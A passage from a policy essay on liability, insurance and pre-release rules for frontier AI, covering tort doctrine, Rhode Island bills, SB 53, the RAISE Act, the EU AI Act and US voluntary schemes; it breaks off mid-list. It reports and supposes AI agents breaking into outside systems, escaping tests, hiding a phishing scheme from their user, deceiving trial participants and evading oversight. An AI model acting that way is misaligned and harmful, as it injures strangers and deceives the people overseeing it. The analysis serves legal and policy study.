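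Weil adds that liability protects people who never chose to use the product. Dissatisfied customers can switch to a competitor, but a stranger whose computer an AI agent breaks into cannot put that pressure on the company. Liability also rewards a company for taking precautions that no regulator has thought of, whereas a company that only has to meet a rule or win approval has little reason to do more once it has done so.

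This argument is convincing for harms that happen often. A developer that underestimates how often its agents break into websites will keep paying damages until it corrects its estimate. In Weil's words, liability "scales automatically with risk", as injured plaintiffs' cases reveal that risk. But if the first large harm is the catastrophe, no earlier cases will have revealed how large the risk was.

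Weil could correctly reply that the prospect of paying is enough to make a company careful before any verdict, but the company then has to rely on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose it might cause $50 billion of harm, which it could afford to pay, and a $200 million precaution would halve the chance. A company that puts the chance at 1% expects to save $250 million and buys the precaution. A company that puts it at 0.1% expects to save only $25 million and doesn't. Liability thus spares society from estimating the risk by leaving that to each developer, and the most optimistic developers take the fewest precautions. They would learn from their mistakes if accidents were frequent, but a single catastrophe would correct their estimates too late. Weil's essay doesn't address this case, or the case of a company that can't pay.

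Liability for small accidents would still reduce the risk of large ones if they had the same causes. A developer that had to pay for every break-in would invest in isolation and monitoring, which would also make it harder for a dangerous model to escape. Liability would be less useful against a system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist control, because there would be no earlier, smaller accidents to sue over.

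Prior rules also need less agreement than Weil suggests. In the judgment-proof example, the $2 billion precaution halves the chance of $1,000 billion of harm, so it is worth buying for anyone who thinks the initial chance is above 0.4%. People who put the chance at 0.5% and at 50% can both vote for the precaution, even though only one of them thinks the company should be allowed to build the model. Disagreement is a serious obstacle to bans and other very expensive rules, but a much smaller one to precautions that are cheap compared with the harm.

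Liability rules are not always easier to agree on than preventive ones. The European Union adopted the AI Act, which imposes duties before harm occurs, but withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive.

### Attackers, careless companies and surprises

The prospect of paying damages won't deter someone who plans mass murder, because they may have little money and may not expect to survive. The threat of prison deters some attackers, and the police can arrest others while they are still preparing, but a law that only punishes misuse fails if the attacker doesn't fear punishment and isn't caught in time. When an attack could kill thousands, keeping the means from the attacker is worth much more than being able to sue afterwards.

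Financial liability can still influence the companies whose help an attacker needs. A developer that had to pay for attacks carried out with its models would have a reason to vet its customers and strengthen its safeguards. For a model with published weights, the threat of liability would have to influence the developer before publication.

Damages work best against careless companies, which want to make money and can usually estimate what an accident would cost. A company that skips monitoring saves on computing, but liability makes that saving less attractive by charging the company for the accidents that follow. This applies to reckless companies too, even those that sincerely want AI to be safe. Liability deters companies less as the possible harm approaches what they are worth, and it works worst on a company close to bankruptcy, which has almost nothing left to lose. Such a company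 might also be tempted to take the largest risks to catch up with its rivals.

Accidents that nobody could foresee are difficult for both approaches. A company can't guard against a danger it hasn't thought of, however much it would have to pay. Under negligence it would probably owe nothing, because it couldn't have been expected to guard against an unforeseeable danger. Strict liability would at least compensate the victims, and it would give the company a reason to look for unknown dangers and take on fewer risky projects. A regulator can't write a specific rule against an unknown danger either, but it can require general precautions that work against many dangers, such as a second barrier or a way to shut everything down quickly. OpenAI's monitoring in September was a precaution of this kind, because it watched for access to the live internet by any route.

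Companies will be tempted to call many accidents unforeseeable, but that claim is becoming harder to believe. After the disclosures of 2026, a developer whose agent escapes a test and breaks into someone else's computer can hardly say that nobody could have predicted it.

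## Liability for harm that nobody intended

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent finds that the easiest way to make money is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that the user never notices. Weil uses this example to show how victims can go without compensation. They can't collect money from software, so they would have to sue under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. Their chances depend on the kind of claim they bring.

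### Four kinds of claim

Fraud is an intentional wrong, and it normally requires someone who knew that a statement was false and wanted another person to rely on it. Neither the user nor the developer fits that description. American courts also treat people as intending a result if they knew it was substantially certain to follow from their actions. But a developer that knows its agents will cheat somebody in one task out of a million doesn't know that a given task will end in fraud, so a victim who sued for fraud would probably lose.

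Negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care. The user wasn't careless, since reasonable supervision would not have revealed the scheme. The victims would therefore have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have protected them, which Weil thinks may be impossible. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, are more optimistic about an almost identical case, in which a model told to make money hacks into bank accounts. They find it plausible that the developer is liable under existing law. Much would depend on whether the court considered the harm foreseeable, and they call foreseeability "nebulous and pliable".

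*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that excusing developers because the harm came about in a new way would misplace responsibility. This seems right, even if the developer argues that it knew agents sometimes misbehave but could not have foreseen the particular scheme. A builder who leaves a pit uncovered should likewise pay even if the person who fell in was walking backwards. Victims who won this point would still have to identify a precaution that the developer failed to take.

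Product liability makes companies pay for harm from defective products. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts have most often said that software isn't a product unless it is part of a physical object, although some states' courts may well decide differently for AI. If a court did treat AI as a product, the victims would probably have to prove a defective design, which usually means comparing the product's risks with its usefulness and with safer alternatives. Their claim might also fail because they lost money, while product liability mainly covers injury and property damage.

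The last possibility is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. People who keep tigers or blast rock with dynamite have to pay for the resulting injuries even if they were careful. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Frontier AI might qualify, since only a few companies develop it and the danger could be very great. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely add to the list and usually don't apply this rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left the manufacturer's control. A developer clearly gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights, but arguably keeps control of an agent that runs on its own computers.

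### Risky agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that the law has faced the difficulty with intentional wrongs before, in a different form. Courts can't read minds, and they often deal with corporations, which have no single mind to read. They therefore either ascribe an intention to the defendant, whatever the defendant was really thinking, or compare the defendant's behaviour with an objective standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done.

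Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law normally requires proof that a human defendant was reckless or acted knowingly, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead owe a duty of reasonable care. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of people who manage other people's money, the program's designers, maintainers and users would owe that higher duty. The responsible party would always be a person or a company rather than the program.

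In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Ayres and Balkin explain that without this protection, fear of lawsuits would discourage people from saying things that are true and important. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect, but its developer does fear lawsuits and might respond by training its models to say nothing about living politicians. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse a malicious speaker for the sake of people who would like to listen. This doesn't fully answer the worry, because the developer here isn't malicious.

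Suppose a model invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. Ayres and Balkin think a court should compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a model doesn't investigate anything before it writes. Its designers should have to choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test the model, keep it up to date and warn users when it is likely to be wrong. If one company trained the model, a second adapted it and a third offered it to the public, each would have duties that matched its role. A user who published the list without checking it could also be liable.

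Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, either the user or the developer could have to pay in the phishing case. They argue that people should not get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI one. An employer generally has to compensate the victims of wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer supervised them well. If a human manager had run the phishing scheme to make money for the business, the owner would probably have to pay, so perhaps the user should too. This gives users a reason to choose their agents carefully, but it is hard on someone who had no way to detect the fraud, and a small business may be unable to pay. The developer would be liable only if it had designed or trained the agent unreasonably.

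Ayres and Balkin limited their claim to the programs that existed in 2024. Since then, some AI agents have written that an action was probably unauthorised and then taken it. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They think this would achieve the practical aims of legal personhood for AI systems without granting it. The two approaches would often give the same result, because both let a court hold the company liable without deciding whether the system has a mind.

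### The decision to build

Courts apply the standard of reasonable care to how people carry out an activity, but rarely to whether they should do it at all. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, Weil points out, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether the driver could have used a lighter car. He expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used established safety techniques, not whether it should have built such a system when nobody knew how to make one safe. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he writes that current law doesn't treat a decision not to build or deploy the system as a precaution the developer should have taken.

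Suppose a well-meaning company expects to make $300 million from a new agent. It has taken every precaution that other developers take, but the agent will still do an average of $500 million of harm to strangers. Under negligence, the company owes nothing and releases the agent, even though the expected harm exceeds the expected earnings. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $500 million, so it waits until better methods have reduced the expected harm to less than $300 million. This is the main reason to prefer strict liability for a technology whose best available precautions may not be good enough.

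Strict liability can also stop projects that are worth the risk. If the agent's customers would gain another $400 million beyond what they paid for it, the total benefit of $700 million would exceed the harm, but the company would still stand to lose $200 million. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that customers can pay higher prices if the benefits really exceed the risks. That works for customers who know what the agent is worth to them, but not when the benefits go to people who never buy anything from the company, such as patients whose treatment came out of AI research.

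### Rhode Island's bills

Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, that would have made the developer liable for harm from the phishing business. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025) is its House companion. The House bill covered models above SB 1047's threshold for computing and cost, and models adapted from those at a cost of more than $10 million. It also covered copies and lightly altered versions of these models.

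A victim who wasn't using the model would have had to prove that the model caused the injury by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a sane adult had done it. The victim would also have had to prove that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The developer would then have been strictly liable, "regardless of the degree of care" it had taken.

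The first condition raises the problem of intentional wrongs again, because fraud requires a state of mind. Under the bill, the court would presume that the model had the relevant mental state if a human who behaved as it did in similar circumstances would have had it. The developer could offer evidence against this in the particular case, but could not argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states. A jury could therefore decide whether a person who sent those emails would have had the required mental state, without settling the open philosophical question of whether an AI system can have one.

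The bill also gave developers two defences. One applied if the model had met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The other applied to a "capabilities failure", where the model performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful if a human did it.

| What happens | Is the developer strictly liable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs a phishing scheme and hides it from the user | Yes | A human who did this would have committed a wrong, and the user could not have anticipated it |
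| The user asks for a phishing scheme | No | The user intended it |
| The user ignores clear signs that the agent cheats people | No | The user could have anticipated it |
| The agent cheats its own user | No | The bill protects only non-users |
| The agent damages a stranger's goods in a way that a careful human might have | No | It met the human standard of care |

Like an employer, the developer would thus have been liable however careful it had been, but only if the model had behaved wrongly. This liability is narrower than that of a tiger's owner, who must pay for harm the tiger causes whether or not its behavior was unreasonable.

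The word "anticipated" could have reduced developers' strict liability over time. As people learn that agents sometimes break rules to reach their goals, it becomes easier to argue that a user could have anticipated it. The bill also suits accidents inside a company badly. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, OpenAI was both the developer and the user. Read literally, the bill would have made OpenAI strictly liable for such a break-in only if the company could not reasonably have anticipated it. Otherwise, the victim would have had to prove negligence.

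The full Senate never voted on SB 358. BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) records that a committee recommended further study in March 2025 and that the bill died in June. Its sponsors argued, in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), that victims of accidental harm would struggle to prove negligence by the developer and would have no claim against an innocent user.

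A new House bill, H 8052, followed in February 2026. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) drops the computing threshold and the restriction to non-users. It also replaces the test of what the user could have anticipated with a test of whether the user or an intermediary was negligent, which solves the first of the two problems with "anticipated". But it gives developers much stronger defences. A developer whose model met the human standard of care would be safe from claims under both existing law and the new act, so some victims could be worse off than they are today.

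The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses, opposed H 8052 because the bill would impose strict liability. According to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026), the bill has not passed. A committee held it for further study in March.

### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Strict liability still can't make a company pay for harm larger than its assets. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. A court can add these damages to the sum that compensates the victim.

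Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or pressures them into taking part, and some of them become seriously ill. Nobody asked it to do this. The company is lucky that the system's misalignment came to light in such a limited way, and could not have counted on that beforehand. An Institute for Law & AI commentary gives example figures for the case. If 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that could give each of them another $20 million in punitive damages.

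Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, here $2 billion. C_P is the victim's own harm, and C_T is all the harm that victims can claim for, so the first fraction is 1/100. E_P measures how much precautions against the victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halved the chance of the injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of E_P across all the victims.

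Suppose 50 of the participants fell ill because the system deceived them, with an E_P of 1, and the other 50 because of an ordinary dosing error, with an E_P of 0.2. The average E_P is 0.6. Each deceived participant would receive about $33.3 million in punitive damages and each of the others about $6.7 million, for the same total of $2 billion. The company would save the most by preventing deception, the fault that might lead to a catastrophe. Without this adjustment, it could reduce its damages by eliminating small accidents of every kind while leaving the larger danger unchanged.

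American courts currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. A legislature could change both rules. But the Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive to ordinary damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be acceptable, and the ratio in the clinical trial is 200 to one.

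Someone also has to estimate the 0.2%. At 0.02% the company would owe $200 million in punitive damages, and at 2% it would owe $20 billion. Weil suggests that tests of the model could show whether it was capable of causing particular catastrophes and how likely it was to try. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he says that juries needn't be accurate as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction, because companies respond to the amount they expect to pay. This is reasonable if there are many cases, but a jury that has just heard from 100 sick people may well be biased.

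The proposal depends most of all on how many near misses there are. Weil explains that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge for harms up to 1,000 times as large as a company can insure against. He told AXRP that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion. If that is the most a court can collect in one case, charging in full for a $1 trillion catastrophe would take successful lawsuits over at least 100 near misses. Companies would have a strong incentive to hide near misses, since an accident that did $10 million of harm could cost them $2 billion. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, society may need to require approval before release, as it does for medicines.

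### What insurers could do

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A company that could not get an affordable policy could not train or deploy its model. The insurer would be a second, more cautious judge of the risk, which is useful if the most optimistic developers are also the most dangerous. Although part of a liability scheme, the requirement would work much like a licence, with an insurer deciding instead of an official.

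Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think insurers would be bad at improving AI safety, because they have been bad at improving computer security. Their *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) recounts that in 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss expanding the cyber insurance market. The hope was that insurers would learn which protections worked and offer discounts to companies that used them, as they do for smoke detectors. The market grew, but the protections didn't improve much.

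Insurers had too little data, because companies rarely had to report cyberattacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were well protected. They sent long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully say that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. An insurer that inspected more thoroughly risked losing customers to a competitor. Most insurers therefore set premiums based on a company's revenue and industry.

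If a developer's insurance premium depends on its revenue, it has little reason to pay for safety. Suppose a $10 million precaution would reduce the claims against the developer from $40 million to $20 million a year. The insurer would keep the whole saving, and the developer would be $10 million worse off. Insurers may even spend money on reducing companies' liability without reducing the danger. Schwarcz and Wolff describe lawyers, supplied by insurers, who discouraged investigators from recording which protections had failed, because victims could use the record in court. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only rules that apply before harm, such as duties to test systems and report incidents, are likely to change developers' behaviour much.

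A catastrophe would be harder still to insure. Insurers rely on their customers being unlikely to suffer losses at the same time, but a fault in one widely used model could affect thousands of customers at once. Many insurers are already withdrawing coverage for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

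The best example on the other side is nuclear power, where American law requires plant operators to carry insurance and caps their liability. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends something similar for AI accidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was at fault, up to a fixed limit, and would have to insure against that liability. Trout thinks the limit makes insurance affordable. He also doubts that raising it far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful, though it might lead them to scale back their work.

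Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies to Schwarcz and Wolff. He works for a company that insures AI, although he did the research before joining it. He notes that nuclear insurers had very little data at first, but they estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of running a reactor. A government report estimated once in 20,000 years. For a country with 100 reactors, that means an incident every four years versus one every 200. The insurers were roughly right. Because they had a lot of money at stake, they studied how accidents could happen and sent engineers to inspect the plants.

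Trout argues that nuclear insurers succeeded where cyber insurers failed because they didn't have to compete for customers. They pooled their money because no single insurer could cover the risk, so a plant that disliked being inspected couldn't switch to another insurer. He wants AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, so that each would have a financial interest in the others' safety. If they refused, the government could make them buy cover from a joint insurer. He also says that cyber insurers have improved and now scan their customers' systems continuously. Even a crude premium rises with the amount of business a company does, so it discourages some risky activity.

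Weil rejects the comparison with nuclear power. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and regulators can write the rules down, but nobody can do this yet for frontier AI. He thinks a cap on liability makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims and not to prevent the catastrophe. He also believes that capped liability and strict regulation together almost entirely stifled nuclear energy. It is also hard to know how much of the improvement in nuclear safety was due to insurers, because government inspectors were supervising the same plants.

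Insurance would add little to what victims of the richest developers could collect. A $10 billion policy increases the resources of a company worth $1 trillion by 1%. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts this and bases his case for insurance on other problems, such as the race for market share and the overconfidence of young companies. His proposal is closer to Schwarcz and Wolff's than it seems, since both want developers to disclose more and Trout agrees that insurers won't regulate developers well without help from public policy. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI (2025) on a draft Californian policy report add that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that expects to owe nothing has no reason to buy cover.

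### The European Union's two directives

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault led to the system's harmful output. The Commission later withdrew the proposal, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision.

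The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts have not settled whether software is one. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their loss, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. The developer of a model can be liable as the maker of a component, and a company that substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer.

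The directive would do little for the victims of the phishing business. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not money lost to fraud. Only individuals can claim, so a company that an AI agent had broken into could not use it. A manufacturer also has a defence if it never put the product on the market or supplied it for use, which would exclude most accidents during training or internal deployment. Another defence, which member states can restrict, applies when nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers understand their models so poorly that this could become an important exception. National negligence law still applies in all these cases, though negligence may be hard to prove.

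### Protection for certified developers

Some proposals would reduce developers' liability in exchange for precautions. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI at the company level, suggested in 2025 that governments authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

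There is a reasonable case for shielding certified developers from liability when others misuse their systems. A voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to join, and they face uncertainty about their liability for misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about that liability, as they have about whether gun manufacturers should pay for mass shootings. A certificate would tell developers in advance what they had to do and spare them from paying for the acts of criminals they had tried to stop.

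If certification protected developers from lawsuits over misuse, victims would lose what may be their only claim against anyone with money. Developers would also have little reason to do more than their certificates required. Certifiers that compete for customers might keep their inspections light, as cyber insurers did. Van der Merwe and colleagues think legislators should be cautious about letting compliance with rules protect a developer from lawsuits. Weil wants any new regulation to state that it doesn't replace tort law.

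A liability shield for misuse would not protect the developer in the case of the phishing business, because the user did nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to blame customers for their agents' misbehaviour, and that claim would sometimes be hard to refute. If the user had told the agent to make money by any means necessary, a court would have to decide whether that was an instruction to commit crimes or a figure of speech. A weaker shield would treat the certificate as evidence of reasonable care, which a victim could rebut by showing that the developer knew about a weakness its certifier had missed.

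## Duties to test, disclose and report

A victim needs records to show that a developer knew about a weakness, but companies have little reason to keep records that would help people sue them. Several governments therefore want developers to look for catastrophic risks and report what they find. Like licensing, these duties apply before any harm occurs, but they don't require developers to get permission to train or release a model.

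The four main duties are to publish a safety plan, assess risks, undergo audits and report incidents. A published plan contains promises that employees, customers and journalists can hold the company to. A risk assessment may reveal a danger the company would rather not know about, and the company would then struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it. An audit brings in an outsider, because people tend to be generous when they assess their own work. Incident reports mostly help everyone else, since one developer's accident can warn others about a fault they share.

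None of this makes a model safer unless somebody acts on the information.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026, after the veto of SB 1047. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which answers part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's question about which computing to count. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

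A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan. The plan must describe how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does if one is, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. If the company makes an important change to the plan, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside assessors were involved.

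The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Conduct counts as a serious crime if it would have been murder, assault, extortion or theft had a human done it, so the definition doesn't require finding a person who intended the harm.

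The definition leaves out information that people could easily find elsewhere, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of marginal risk. It also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so the law does little about the bad principal problem when that government is the principal.

A developer's intent hardly matters under SB 53. A company with good motives has the same duties as any other, and it violates the law if it fails to follow its own plan, even by accident. The exception is for false statements about risk, which the law excuses if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely but carelessly misdescribes its precautions could still be fined.

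A large developer can be fined at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause mentions only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report serious incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to report them.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company. This protection may matter more than the fines, because those employees may be the only people who can contradict the company's account.

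### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, but she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed on amendments with the legislature and signed them in March 2026.

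The amendments brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the law now defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalties were cut by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The law firm Davis Polk summarises the duties as filing disclosures, publishing detailed risk management documents and reporting safety incidents, with the heaviest obligations on large developers.

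New York differs from California most in who can add to the rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives reports. The New York office might be able to specify what an adequate risk assessment involves without waiting for the legislature, which would be useful when the technology changes every few months.

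The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission's power to fine developers began on 2 August 2026. A fine can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

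The Commission can impose such a fine only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. State of mind therefore matters more in Europe than in California, but a company can be fined without having intended any harm.

Developers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. One commitment concerns who inside a company answers for risk, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret it. A company has to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It also has to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Someone at OpenAI with clear responsibility for risk might have realised what the agents' message board meant before the Hugging Face breach.

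| Measure | Who it covers | What triggers a duty | Maximum penalty | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Release, internal use, incidents | $1 million per violation | Only for false statements |
| RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developing frontier models, incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | Nobody needs to have intended harm |
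| EU AI Act (fines possible since August 2026) | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Placing a model on the EU market, incidents | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | The violation must be intentional or negligent |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Developers who volunteer models with advanced hacking abilities | A planned release | None | No |
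| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Six companies | Training and deployment | None | Depends on the companies' good faith |

### Voluntary schemes in Washington

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary cooperation from developers. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval. Because the tests cover only hacking, a model that could help someone make a virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

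The order also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Intent matters a great deal in these cases because the main computer crime statute the order cites generally requires intentional access without permission. The statute is therefore much better suited to prosecuting a criminal who uses a chatbot to hack than a company whose agent broke into a government website while doing research that nobody expected to involve hacking.

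The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. Outsiders can't easily judge how serious these gaps are. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised the framework in August but had not published it.

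According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the framework applies only to models whose weights the developer keeps private. That seems backwards, since a test before release may be the last chance to stop a dangerous open-weight model.

In the same report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, calls the system "soft compliance". In her view, a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. There is some evidence for this, since the government had already made Anthropic suspend access to two of its models in June.

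On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
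2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

On paper, the accord is stricter than SB 53 because it explicitly covers training and calls for an outside audit, while SB 53 only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. But the accord names no auditors and has no legal force, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. Duball adds in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

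In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves questions unanswered. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they agreed to. One critic they quote, the computer scientist Robin Jia, says it is crucial that the leading companies' intentions match the interests of the American public. He is right, but good intentions aren't enough. Three of the signatories had already disclosed that their models had got into other people's systems, which none of the three had wanted.

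Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." In a speech the same day, Senator Brian Schatz argued against trusting them to do so. Schatz asked whether companies approaching the largest stock market flotations in history would really put regulating themselves ahead of profit, and said his question was not about any individual chief executive.

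Schatz was supporting a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would have required safety plans, incident reports and government access to models before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it that day, objecting that it gave too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department. In July, the Congressional Research Service described another proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft that would outline frameworks for transparency and assessment, and security testing of frontier models. A discussion draft imposes no duties, so for now the binding American rules of this kind come from the states.

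### Danger that appears before release

SB 53 covers some of what happens inside a company. A large developer must review the risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Its plan must also address the risks of internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These provisions improve on the pattern Kwon and Casper complained about, in which AI law tends to start when a product reaches the market.

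The law still leaves room for argument because it doesn't define internal use. The OpenAI agent that reached the live internet in September was in the middle of a training run, and a company's lawyers might say that training a model isn't using it. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to "development, storage, use, or deployment", which favours a broader reading of the law as a whole, but the duty to send summaries mentions only internal use.

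The duty to report incidents is much narrower than the name suggests. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
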